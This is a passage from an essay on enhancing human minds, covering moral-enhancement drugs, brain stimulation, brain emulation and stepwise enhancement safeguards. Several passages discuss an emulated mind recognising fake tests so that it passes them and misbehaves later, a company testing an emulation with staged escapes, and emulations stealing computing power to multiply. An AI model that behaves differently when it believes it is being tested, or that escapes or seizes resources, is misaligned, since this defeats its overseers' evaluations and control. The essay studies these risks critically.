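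Persson and Savulescu go further with an imaginary computer called the God Machine. It watches everyone's thoughts and, if someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, makes them change their mind without noticing. They accept that this would remove a freedom, but think the victims' safety is worth more. *Enharrisment*, their later reply to Harris, explains that the machine isn't a moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. Joan's friends might still prefer it to a drug, since it would work whatever her motives were. But the machine would have to recognise a murder in Joan's plans when nobody can follow her thinking. She might also cause deaths through a long series of decisions, none of which looks like a decision to kill.

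The reply about freedom is convincing. Someone who has become kinder through a drug isn't a robot. But the reply doesn't show that anybody had the right to make Joan kinder, and that question is harder to settle.

### Citalopram and the price of a shock

Citalopram is a common antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram in one session, a placebo in another, and a drug that acts on a different messenger in a third. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. Each time, the volunteers judged dilemmas such as whether you may push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five workers.

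People on citalopram were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was vivid and personal, like the push, and not when they could save the five by flipping a switch. This change was nearly the opposite of the one Koenigs and colleagues had found in patients with prefrontal damage. Unlike those patients, the volunteers on citalopram also became less likely to reject an unfair share of some money. But *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that the drug had almost no effect on the moral judgements of people who scored low on empathy. If that holds more widely, citalopram would do little for the people who most worry Persson and Savulescu.

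A later experiment, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), measured what people would actually do. About 175 people chose between amounts of money and numbers of painful electric shocks, which would go either to themselves or to a stranger.

| Drug | Money given up to spare themselves a shock | Money given up to spare a stranger a shock |
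|---|---|---|
| Placebo | about 35p | about 44p |
| Citalopram | about 60p | about 73p |
| Levodopa | about 35p | about 35p |

This is a large effect for a single dose. But citalopram raised both prices by about 70%, so it seems to have made people more averse to pain in general rather than more concerned for others. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, removed the extra concern people normally showed for the stranger. Some drugs people take to help them concentrate also act on dopamine, so a cognitive enhancer might make someone slightly more selfish.

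These experiments tested people within hours of a single dose. Siegel and Crockett mention a study in which people behaved less selfishly in a version of the prisoner's dilemma after taking citalopram for two weeks, which is still a short time. Tens of millions of people take similar drugs, many for years. If the drugs made people strikingly more moral, their families would probably have noticed.

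### Oxytocin

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, once looked more promising. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo, then had them play a game in which they could send money to a stranger who might keep it all. Of the 29 men who had oxytocin, 45% sent the maximum, compared with 21% of the 29 who had the placebo. Newspapers started calling oxytocin the trust hormone.

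Carsten De Dreu and colleagues then reported that oxytocin makes people favour their own group. In experiments published in 2011, Dutch men considered dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one man, who had a Dutch, German or Arab name, to save several others. After a placebo, the name made little difference. After oxytocin, the men were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with a foreign one. The researchers found much clearer signs of favouritism towards the Dutch than of hostility towards foreigners.

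Neither finding is very secure. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020), including one of the original researchers, repeated the trust experiment with 677 men and found no overall effect. Hasse Walum and colleagues (2016) estimated that the typical oxytocin experiment on healthy people had only a 16% chance of detecting an effect of the size they thought likely.

Low power also makes positive results less believable. Suppose researchers test 100 possible effects of oxytocin, of which 20 are real. With 16% power, they will detect about three of these. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about four of the other 80 will look real by chance. More than half of the positive results will be wrong, even if everybody is honest and publishes everything. De Dreu's experiments had only a few dozen men in each condition, so the evidence that oxytocin makes people clannish is about as weak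 as the evidence that it makes them trusting.

### Brain stimulation, MDMA and psilocybin

Researchers can also pass a weak current through the scalp to make part of the brain somewhat more or less active. Michel Maréchal and colleagues (2017) had 145 people report their own die rolls and paid them for some results but not others. Honest players would have reported a winning roll half the time. People who received fake stimulation reported one about 68% of the time, and people whose right prefrontal cortex was stimulated did so about 58% of the time. The current seemed to help people who felt torn between honesty and money to report honestly, but it didn't change the few who cheated at every opportunity.

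Christian Ruff and colleagues (2013) got a more worrying result when they stimulated a nearby area. The current made people share more money when the other player could punish them, but less when the other player couldn't. An examiner who tested Joan only in the clinic, where people could still hold her to account, might wrongly conclude that such a treatment had made her more generous.

In a trial by Olivia Choy and colleagues (2018), 81 adults read about imaginary assaults the day after real or fake electrical brain stimulation. Those who'd had the real stimulation said they'd be less likely to commit the assaults than the others did. But when they could take out their aggression by sticking pins in a picture of a doll, both groups used about as many pins. Jie Hu and colleagues (2026) made 44 people slightly more generous by stimulating frontal and parietal areas of the brain in rhythm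 with each other. They measured the effect during the stimulation, so it may have ended when the current did.

MDMA, also known as ecstasy, makes many people feel affectionate for a few hours. In a study of 32 people, Cédric Hysek and colleagues (2014) found that it increased empathy and generosity, mainly in men, but made people worse at recognising negative emotions such as fear and sadness. That is a drawback, since a guardian should probably be able to tell when a child is frightened. Anthony Gabay and colleagues (2019) had 20 men play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on the drug. The men cooperated more with trustworthy partners but not with untrustworthy ones, so the drug hadn't simply made them gullible.

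Thomas Pokorny and colleagues (2017) similarly found that psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, increased emotional empathy in about thirty people but didn't change how they judged moral dilemmas. In a trial with 51 depressed patients, Julia Jungwirth and colleagues (2025) found that a single dose increased empathy for at least two weeks, mostly in response to other people's happiness. That is one of the longest-lasting effects in a controlled trial, but recovering from depression might itself make people more responsive to others. Most patients can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so their expectations may also have affected their answers.

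The most dramatic case of lasting change is an anecdote. The journalist Rachel Nuwer tells of an American white nationalist leader who took MDMA in a laboratory study and afterwards told the researchers he had realised love was the most important thing. But activists had recently exposed him and he had lost his job, so he already had reasons to reconsider his views. He later said he still had to work at getting rid of his old prejudices.

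### Why a reliable effect might not be enough

Suppose a drug did make people much more empathic for life. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) told students about Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for a treatment, and let them move her ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. Of the students asked to imagine how she felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective. The first group favored Sheri because they had imagined her feelings and not the other children's, not because they were worse people. A more empathic Joan might greatly help the children in her care at the expense of children she'd never heard of, and cognitive enhancement would let her do this on a much larger scale.

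A motive that works well in an ordinary mind may also work differently in an enhanced one. Citalopram affected judgements about pushing a man to his death, but not about killing him with a switch. A nurse deals with people she can see and touch. If the enhanced Joan affects the world mostly by designing things and giving instructions, nearly all the harm she could do would be indirect, like killing with a switch, and the drug might never make her hesitate. If she can instead vividly picture the distant victims of everything she does, she might become unable to make any large decision, since almost all of them hurt somebody. Nobody has tested how any of these drugs affects a person whose intelligence has also changed, so the clinic would be combining two treatments without knowing how they interact.

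Then somebody has to decide what counts as better. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What moral virtues should we enhance* (2011) observes that the greater reluctance to harm one person might seem an improvement to a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, but an impairment to a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results. Harris and Sarah Chan have asked whether Schuringa would have attacked the bomber if he had been more averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the experiments concerned harm to innocent people, and that the other passengers held back because they were afraid, not because they thought it would be wrong to stop the bomber. That is a good reply about Schuringa, but it doesn't settle the trolley cases, on which decent people disagree.

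Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, argues that calling such drugs moral enhancements assumes a disputed account of what acting morally is, and that by the same standard alcohol would sometimes count as one. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 articles and found that one of the main disputes was whether people could ever agree on what it should involve. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, still described the debate as extremely polarised. People might agree on a short list of changes, such as taking less pleasure in cruelty, but it would leave out most of what Joan's friends want to know, including whether she would overrule them for their own good.

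### Offering the two only together

In a March 2026 comment on *New cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Riccardo Zucco suggested a way to combine the treatments. If a charity someday offers free cognitive enhancement, it could require recipients to have a moral upgrade too, such as more compassion or less biased thinking. This would be a condition of the subsidy, not a law. Zucco admitted that it raises hard questions about paternalism and about who defines moral improvement.

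The proposal has two advantages over a general campaign for moral enhancement. Few people would take a drug just to become more scrupulous, but many might take one as a condition of getting a much better memory. The proposal also targets people who are about to become more powerful, whose better motives would do the most good.

Whether they would really consent depends on what happens to those who refuse. If enhancement is a luxury, Joan can turn down the offer and go on being a nurse, and the condition is no worse than a scholarship that requires you to study medicine. If most employers expect enhanced staff, refusing could end her career, and poorer people would have to let a charity adjust their characters to keep up. Richer people could pay full price elsewhere and skip the moral part, so the condition would bind only those who had the least power to begin with.

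Even if nobody pressured Joan, she would be agreeing to change the values she uses to decide what to agree to. If she can stop the treatment later, she may do so once she is enhanced, as soon as it gets in her way. If she can't, she will be stuck with the clinic's idea of goodness even after she finds a mistake in it. She could reasonably accept that risk, as people do when they make a binding promise, but an embryo can't, and embryo selection may be the first method to work. Zucco later suggested working on methods for adults, who can choose for themselves. In the same discussion, tsvibt proposed a possible international rule that no government should force its subjects to have particular personality traits, though he thought it might be hard to define.

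A condition like this would also turn away some good candidates. Someone who refuses because she doesn't trust the clinic to improve her conscience may be the kind of person we'd want. A con artist like Cynthia would accept the condition, so the charity would still need to look at people's records.

If one in ten volunteers would abuse great power, as assumed earlier, a group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one abuser. A moral upgrade that halved each person's risk would cut that chance to about 40%. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but no existing drug comes close to showing such an effect. And if the clinic felt reassured and treated twenty people instead of ten, the chance would go back up to 64%.

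## Emulated brains: speed, copying and redesign

A clinic could try a combination of treatments on one copy of Joan before giving it to the others, but the copies would have to be brain emulations. The same technology could run a mind at a thousand times normal speed, or rearrange it more thoroughly than any surgeon could. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and it's doubtful that anyone has emulated a fly's.

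### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how researchers try to emulate a brain. While an animal is alive, they record the activity of its neurons. After it dies, they cut its brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph them, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers then write a program that models the neurons with equations, adjust the equations until the program's activity matches the recordings, and connect the program to a real or simulated body.

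The slicing destroys the brain, so the original Joan would be dead, and her friends would be dealing with a program that remembered her life. It's unclear whether that program would be Joan. Kent (2019) suggests in *Replication Ethics* that we may not yet know the facts that matter. Before the discovery of DNA, people could reasonably have thought that a child's father was whoever acted as its father, and genetics later gave some of them a reason to think otherwise. Joan's friends can leave this question open, because either way they need to know whether the program shares Joan's values and is safe.

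Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A chatbot trained on Joan's diaries might write just like her, but if her friends asked about a childhood holiday she had never written about, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Her friends could also infer little from the chatbot's kindness about how it would behave in a situation the diaries didn't cover.

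### What a wiring map leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues found that progress in 2025 depended heavily on the size of the animal.

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Best simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About half | Reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain, both sexes | Tens of thousands | Predict some circuits for feeding and grooming |
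| Young zebrafish | Whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce some eye movements and swimming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre | Up to about a million | Cover parts of the brain, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples from patients | Approach full size, with very simplified neurons |

The human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain.

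In September 2026, researchers published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it contains 166,000 neurons. The nerve cord carries signals to and from the body, so programmers can use the map to control a simulated fly. Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that most of these flies weren't really using their senses to control their movements. One that seemed to play a rhythm game had learned a single track, made little use of what it saw, and couldn't play any other.

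Philip Shiu and colleagues published a more serious fly model in 2024, and it shows how much a map leaves out. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes how the model works. Each neuron adds up its inputs, fires when they reach a threshold, and starts again. Every neuron has the same threshold, because nobody can measure them all. The map supplies only which neurons connect and how many times, and another program predicts from the photographs which chemical each connection uses. Mineault adds that the model converts the number of connections into strength using one constant for the whole brain, which the researchers found by trial and error.

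The model still works surprisingly well. When researchers switch on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads to the neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis to eat. They also tested its predictions on live flies, and some were correct.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), Eon's chief executive claimed that the fly behaved with 91% accuracy and was conscious in a limited way, but neuroscientists considered the published evidence insufficient. Mineault says nobody has uploaded a fly. He is surely right if uploading means emulation, since a model that gives every neuron the same settings can't reproduce the causes of a fly's behaviour in much detail.

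A wiring map would also reveal less about Joan than about a fly. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, while learning matters much more in a mammal's cortex. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that researchers need many more maps to find out how much even flies' brains differ from one another. Such individual differences matter here because Joan's friends care mainly about what makes her different from other people.

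Larger simulations don't solve this problem. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a supercomputer model of a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. Researchers built the model from databases that combine results from many animals, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse.

Brain mapping is getting much cheaper. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that a 2023 study estimated a complete mouse map would cost at least $7 billion and take up to 17 years. The essay suggests that five years and $100 million might now be enough, and predicts a human emulation within the next few decades. At the same cost per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

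Measuring how a particular person's neurons behave may remain difficult for longer. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to model the human brain using data collected over five years, and notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* summarises a review arguing that models of individual people will probably combine detailed maps of small samples, statistics about typical brains, and scans of the person. Such a model of Joan would resemble an average person except where a scanner could detect how she differed.

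### A thousand years in one

Suppose someone makes an accurate emulation of Joan. Speeding it up seems the safest change, because it leaves her design alone. Hanson, the economist who worries about cultural drift, thinks a brain should obviously still work if all its parts sped up by the same factor. Evolution couldn't have tried this, because neurons can only go so fast. Our current speed therefore doesn't suggest that running faster has a hidden drawback.

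The objection is that the brain's timing suits a particular body and world. An animal learns to connect a bell with food that arrives two seconds later, but usually not with food that arrives half an hour later. At a thousand times normal speed, two seconds would feel to Joan like 33 minutes. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) suggests speeding up the surroundings too. Fast emulations would live mostly in virtual worlds, and those that needed physical bodies could use robots about two millimetres tall, since small bodies can move faster. This should work, but Joan would no longer live in the same world as her friends.

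The speed-up also has to include every process that matters. Suppose the program handles stress hormones separately and somebody forgets to speed them up. Hormones that normally take an hour to clear would affect Joan for six weeks of her own time, so she might stay angry for that long after one quarrel. A careful programmer would avoid this mistake, but only for known processes. tsvibt points out that researchers know something about what happens inside a neuron within a second, but very little about what happens over more than about five seconds.

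Even a perfect speed-up would separate her from other people.

| In the ordinary world | For Joan at 1,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|
| A friend's five-second remark | 83 minutes |
| An hour's dinner | About six weeks |
| A week between examinations | About 19 years |
| A year | 1,000 years |

Joan could slow down for dinner, but for her, years would have passed since the last one. She would need other fast people for company, and they might influence her more than her old friends did. A thousand years of work might also bore her in ways we don't know about, because nobody has lived that long.

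Her values would have more time to change too. The studies of people in their twenties suggested that the correlation between someone's values now and four years later might be about 0.91 after allowing for random error. If values kept changing at that rate, the correlation would fall below 0.1 after a century, which Joan would live through in just over five weeks. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because values seem to settle with age, but no study has followed anyone for a hundred years.

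The clinic could deal with this by pausing her for examinations. Suppose it does so after every month she experiences, which takes about 43 minutes to run, and each examination takes a day. She would then live through roughly one month per day, or about thirty times normal speed. The time needed for examinations would therefore limit her safe speed, however fast the computer was. The clinic would also be under pressure to skip examinations, since a competitor that skipped them could get about thirty times as much work from the same mind.

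### Testing copies and choosing among them

The clinic could use copies to see what Joan would do with great power before anyone gave it to her. This would be very useful, because the Swiss experiments suggested that being honest beforehand doesn't protect people from the effects of power. The clinic could put 300 copies in charge of imaginary people's savings, each in a different situation, and count the thefts. If none of them stole, the clinic could be about 95% confident that the chance of theft in a situation of that kind was below 1%.

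The result would be reliable only if the copies thought the savings were real. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, compare an emulation under test to a prisoner who may behave well in order to be released, without sharing the prison's aims. If the enhanced Joan can recognize any fake bank her examiners can build, she can pass every test and steal later. Testing her before the enhancement would avoid this problem, but the clinic wants to know what she is like afterwards.

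A small remaining risk matters more if the clinic then runs many copies. With a 0.5% chance of theft per copy, a thousand copies would include five thieves on average. If the risk comes from a flaw they all share, there would usually be no thieves, but occasionally a thousand.

Emulated brains would probably be many copies of very few people. Kent notes that scanning one brain and copying the result should be cheaper than scanning many different brains. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy in which most workers are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and many copies exist only for the few hours a task takes.

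Such a population could change its values without any individual changing hers. Suppose one copy of Joan in a thousand has come to care more about work than about people, and in each round of copying, employers make twice as many copies of each worker like her as of each of the others. After ten rounds, about half of all the Joans will put work first, and after twenty rounds about 99.9% will. Selection could therefore act on Joan's values as it does on a society's, but it would favor whichever copies employers preferred.

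Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that this pressure would favour groups of related copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy that doesn't mind deletion is cheaper to employ because her owner can replace her with a fresh copy whenever she gets tired, and copies that trust one another spend less on guarding against each other. Shulman thought these groups might override human values, but might also more easily solve problems that require very large-scale cooperation.

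Selection could equally favour copies that keep their promises, if employers valued that enough to pay for it. But employers might want copies to keep promises made to them, and care much less about how the copies treated everyone else.

### Redesign and the parts of the brain that care

An emulated brain is a program, so anyone with full access to it can change anything in it. tsvibt lists what such access would allow, such as reading any part of the mind, rerunning a thought, and comparing two versions that differ in one detail. Hanson suggested adding neurons to every region in the same proportion, then searching for better proportions. But if Deacon is right about Williams syndrome, the relative sizes of brain regions affect how a child feels about strangers, so the search would change Joan's feelings as well as her intellect. And if the programmers keep whichever version solves the most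 problems, the search won't protect her affection for the children.

tsvibt thinks emulation is more likely to distort someone's values than any other method of enhancement, even if nobody tries to redesign her. The structures below the cortex have a lot to do with what we care about. They are also more varied than the cortex, so modelling them accurately would take much more scientific work. Programmers would copy what they could and fill in the rest by seeing what worked, whereas other people and ordinary life shape a child. The other methods start with a working human brain and modify it, but an emulation has to be made to work from nothing.

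Neuron counts support his concern. The cortex and the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, contain about 99% of a human brain's neurons. The remaining 1% includes the hypothalamus, which controls hunger and many hormones, and the cells that make dopamine. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as covering the whole brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, so a model could meet that threshold without any of these cells. They set other conditions for an emulation, but a project that measured its progress by neurons alone could easily leave the cells behind a person's motives until last.

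Suppose an early copy of Joan speaks sluggishly until somebody raises a setting in her dopamine system. The programmers would probably be delighted, but the adjustment might also change her behaviour in ways they don't notice. Doctors took years to recognise that some Parkinson's patients on dopamine drugs were becoming compulsive gamblers, even though the patients' families could tell them, and the programmers might have nobody to tell them about a change in Joan.

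This argument is strong for early emulations, which will have large gaps to fill, but weaker for very accurate ones. When testing what works, the programmers could also ask her friends' opinion and reject any version that seemed cold towards the children. Her friends would have to watch her behaviour for months, because someone like EVR would do well in an interview.

Bostrom hoped in *Superintelligence* that emulations would inherit human motives, and that people would understand their abilities better than those of other machines. He is probably right about the motives if the copy is accurate, because they come with the rest of the brain, but tsvibt is probably right if the copy is only accurate enough to be useful. Companies may sell emulations once they are useful, before they are accurate.

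Bostrom also worried, as tsvibt does, that partial success at emulation would show engineers how to build brain-like machines that weren't copies of anybody. The Asimov Press essay explains that its author began studying emulation hoping it would give AI human values, but is now less sure because AI is developing so quickly.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg worried more about power than about value drift. They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They thought, less confidently, that it might also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, since more people could then be among the first emulations. They also thought a lot depended on computer security, because emulations that could steal computing power could multiply without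 anyone's permission.

Their second suggestion conflicts with tsvibt's objection, because the less people understand about a brain, the more gaps programmers have to fill by trial and error. A larger first group would help stop any one person from dominating, but it would help much less if the same guesses had distorted everyone in it. The first suggestion avoids this problem only if the early emulations are accurate.

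The chance to develop emulation while computers are still slow may also be passing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that data are now the main shortage, and that large computer clusters can already run very simplified models nearly the size of a human brain. These models are still slow; Bradley and Saad mention a 2021 simulation of a human-sized cerebellum that ran 600 times slower than a real one. But if the data take another thirty years to collect, the first good emulation may arrive when computers can run thousands of fast copies at once.

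### What the clinic owes to the copies

Testing would reduce many of these risks, but a copy of Joan who can think and feel as she did may be a person, and the tests may harm her. Bradley and Saad illustrate this with a story about Emma, an emulation that a company makes in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is an incoherent average of them all, and the company adjusts her by trial and error. Her mind takes the equivalent of several million years to resemble even that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and about another million to become coherent.

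Once she can think clearly, the company tests her values. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, to see whether she'll copy herself or attack her enemies. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. It also makes her feel fear whenever she has a thought it doesn't want, until she stops having that thought. It gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. This stage takes about ten million years of her time but less than two calendar years.

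Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, including deceiving, brainwashing, confining and exploiting her. It also deletes many versions of her, each of whom may have been a separate person. The company might call the deletions self-defence, but Bradley and Saad answer that many of those versions were too confused to threaten anyone, and that the company created the danger by making her. Both answers seem right, although they would be weaker if a copy were actually attacking people. Bradley and Saad think such projects should wait until someone has worked out how to do the testing ethically, which they don't claim is impossible.

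Joan's case is better than Emma's in one respect, because she could agree to the tests before her scan, and each copy would remember agreeing. But a copy who learns that she is the one facing a false bereavement might want to withdraw, and it's hard to see why her memory of a promise should allow the clinic to refuse. If the clinic lets copies withdraw, though, its results will describe only those who stayed.

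Kent asks whether living the same life many times is worth many times as much as living it once, or only about as much. The same question applies to suffering. If identical suffering counts only once, the clinic could repeat a painful test on identical copies without doing further harm, but it would learn nothing, because copies in identical situations would all do the same thing. Useful tests have to differ, so the copies would have different experiences and gradually become different people.

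The amount of testing matters too. If each of the 300 savings tests lasted a week, the copies would live through a little under six years in total, compared with Emma's ten million. Joan might reasonably accept that to protect other people, especially if most of those weeks were pleasant. The clinic could also store the copies afterwards instead of deleting them, and run them again later. But if a copy turned out to be faulty and in distress, somebody would have to decide whether to restart her, leave her switched off, or repair her so heavily that she became someone else. Joan could leave instructions before the scan, but she would be deciding for a person whose condition she might not be able to imagine.

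## Procedures for enhancing a person step by step

Joan's clinic could restore an emulation of her from a saved copy if an enhancement went wrong, but much of what it does to her own brain may be permanent. The clinic therefore has to decide beforehand how far to go, how fast, and who can stop the process. The proposed rules come mostly from online essays and their comments, and nobody has tried any of them on an enhanced person.

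### How far to go

The simplest rule is to limit the total amount of enhancement. tsvibt chose a limit of seven standard deviations because he thinks that making AI safe will probably mean solving philosophical problems that nobody alive could solve in the few decades available. Aiming for just enough ability to solve them is a sensible way to set a limit, but it gives Joan's friends no reason to think that seven standard deviations is safe.

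The limit would also be hard to enforce. If parents aimed for a child at exactly seven, about one child in six would come out near eight or higher, because the genetic scores that tsvibt relies on explain only about 12% of the variance in IQ. No test could show when an adult had reached seven. A clinic could more easily limit what it puts in, such as the number of electrodes or new neurons, but it wouldn't know how much ability they would produce.

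### One moderate step per generation

Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, limits the size of each step instead. He accepts Agar's case against radical enhancement, but thinks it applies only to people who change radically within their own adult lives. If a whole society takes a moderate enhancement and keeps its values, the next generation can take another moderate step once the higher level has become normal. After enough generations, people will be radically enhanced by our standards, though nobody will have changed radically within their own life.

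Brennan adds that each enhancement must be moderate compared with the person's own baseline, which researchers should measure at the age of two or later. Before then a child has only a rudimentary identity, and people on average remember nothing from before their third birthday. As the total enhancement grows, more of it therefore has to happen before birth or in early childhood. If the only available next step is radical, Brennan says society mustn't take it. At one standard deviation every 25 years, an enhancement of seven standard deviations would take 175 years, and Joan could have one modest improvement at most.

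An advantage of the plan is that each generation grows up among people only one step behind, who can follow most of what it says and correct it. The long breaks also leave time for slow problems to appear. Brennan thinks the breaks would keep society from depending on enhancement, so people could always give it up. That seems optimistic, because if enhanced engineers design the power stations, somebody with the same abilities will have to maintain them.

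It's less clear that the plan protects values. It makes the largest changes to people who have no values yet, so no individual loses any, but their descendants might still care about things we would hate. Brennan concedes that they may feel as distant from us as we do from *Homo erectus*, and he considers this acceptable for the sake of progress.

It's also hard to say when a step stops being moderate. One of the signs Brennan gives of radical enhancement is that enhanced and unenhanced people can no longer relate to each other. Joan's friends could watch for that, but people who compare each generation only with its parents may never see it, however large the total change.

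Brennan makes one exception, for someone whose group had refused enhancement, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, but who later wants to catch up. She would have to change radically all at once. He would allow this case by case, with an assessment like those for voluntary euthanasia, because her old identity might not survive. Joan's treatment would be very similar, except that she would have no enhanced society to join and no enhanced people to check her.

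### Gandhi and the weaker pill

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines that Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi is then offered a million dollars to take a weaker pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he could give the money to charity and would still be extremely peaceful. He might decide that he can safely take five pills. But after five, he cares slightly less about pacifism, so he is willing to take five more. If each round of five removes a twentieth of his remaining reluctance, he will have lost more than half of it after fourteen rounds, without ever agreeing to a change that seemed large to him.

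Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to set a limit before he takes the first pill. He could swear to stop at five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. It helps if the limit stands out, as midnight does for someone who wants to stop playing a computer game. The arrangement with the friend works as long as Gandhi still wants his possessions and can't persuade his friend to spare them. It would be less reliable for the enhanced Joan, who would be much better than Gandhi at persuading her friends.

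Gradual change gives people time to notice and reverse a mistake, but it also lets each version of Joan judge the next by standards that have already changed. In a discussion under *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, one person worried that a much faster copy of themselves would soon have different values, and another replied that people usually endorse how their values have changed. But Gandhi would probably also endorse his changed values after seventy pills, so a person's endorsement is weak evidence that the change was good.

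### Measuring from the beginning

The clinic can keep the standard fixed by comparing Joan after each step with how she was before the first. Suppose its tests can detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in how much she cares about other people, and each of twenty steps lowers her score by 0.19. Comparing her only with how she was one step earlier would miss every drop, but comparing her with how she was at the start would detect the decline after the second step, when it reaches 0.38.

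| After step | Fall since the last step | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 3.80 |

If the clinic compares each score only with the previous one, all twenty steps pass, and someone who started out average would end up caring less than all but about one person in 14,000. If it compares each score with the first, the second step sets off the alarm.

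Real tests aren't this precise. Suppose, as before, that random error alone would reduce the correlation between two rounds of a questionnaire to 0.85. Two scores from someone who hasn't changed would typically differ by about 0.55 standard deviations. To distinguish a shift of 0.2 from chance, the clinic would need Joan to fill in about thirty equivalent questionnaires before the treatment and thirty more after each step, and she would soon remember her answers. The clinic would also need other evidence, such as her conduct and her friends' reports.

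Untreated people's values also change. The correlation estimated earlier for people in their twenties was 0.91 over four years. If that comes from steady change, a young adult typically shifts by about 0.2 on any one value in a year, and about a third of untreated young adults would set off the alarm. Joan is older and would probably shift less, but the clinic would still need an untreated group to compare her with. It should also investigate an alarm before reversing anything, because her new concern for pigs might set one off.

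### Watching her own mind

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* relies mainly on Joan's own introspection as a safeguard, and predicts that enhancement will improve it. The essay acknowledges that most people hardly try to guide their own motives. Someone with depression may want to enjoy the things she used to enjoy but have no idea how to.

The treatment would have to leave Joan able to notice what her mind was doing. For a brain implant, the essay suggests converting the results of the added processing back into ordinary brain activity every few stages, so that she could notice them as she notices her own thoughts. The author doesn't know how to build this and is waiting for experiments on how neurons learn. An emulated Joan could inspect every part of her mind directly, but she could have a record of what billions of simulated neurons are doing and still not know what she wants.

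Introspection can also fail when she most needs it. Patients with brain stimulators missed changes that their relatives noticed, and Fred sincerely believed he wanted justice. Brennan recommends feedback from friends and experts as well as self-observation, which seems wise. He also expects people who choose enhancement to cope with personality changes better than patients do, because they will be prepared. That may spare Joan some distress, but expecting to feel different may also make her slower to report a worrying change.

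### Small parts and saved copies

The commenter who recommended looking for people who had kept promises that required sacrifice also posted a list of ideas for improving a mind safely. One is to add or replace small parts one at a time while keeping the overall structure. Another is to keep an earlier version of yourself that examines the new one and can undo the change. How feasible each idea is depends on the enhancement method.

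| Method | Can the clinic go in small steps? | Can it undo a step? | Who could judge as the earlier Joan would? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Yes, by raising the dose | Usually, by stopping | Joan, once the drug wears off |
| Electrodes | Yes, by using a few at a time | Partly, since her brain will have adapted | Joan with the current off, roughly |
| Transplanted neurons | Yes, one graft at a time | Probably not, once they connect | Friends, with her written wishes |
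| Gene editing in an adult | Yes, a few variants at a time | Perhaps the DNA, but not its effects | Friends, with her written wishes |
| Edited embryo | Only from one generation to the next | No | Nobody, as there was no earlier self |
| Emulation | Yes | Yes, by restoring a saved copy | The saved copy |

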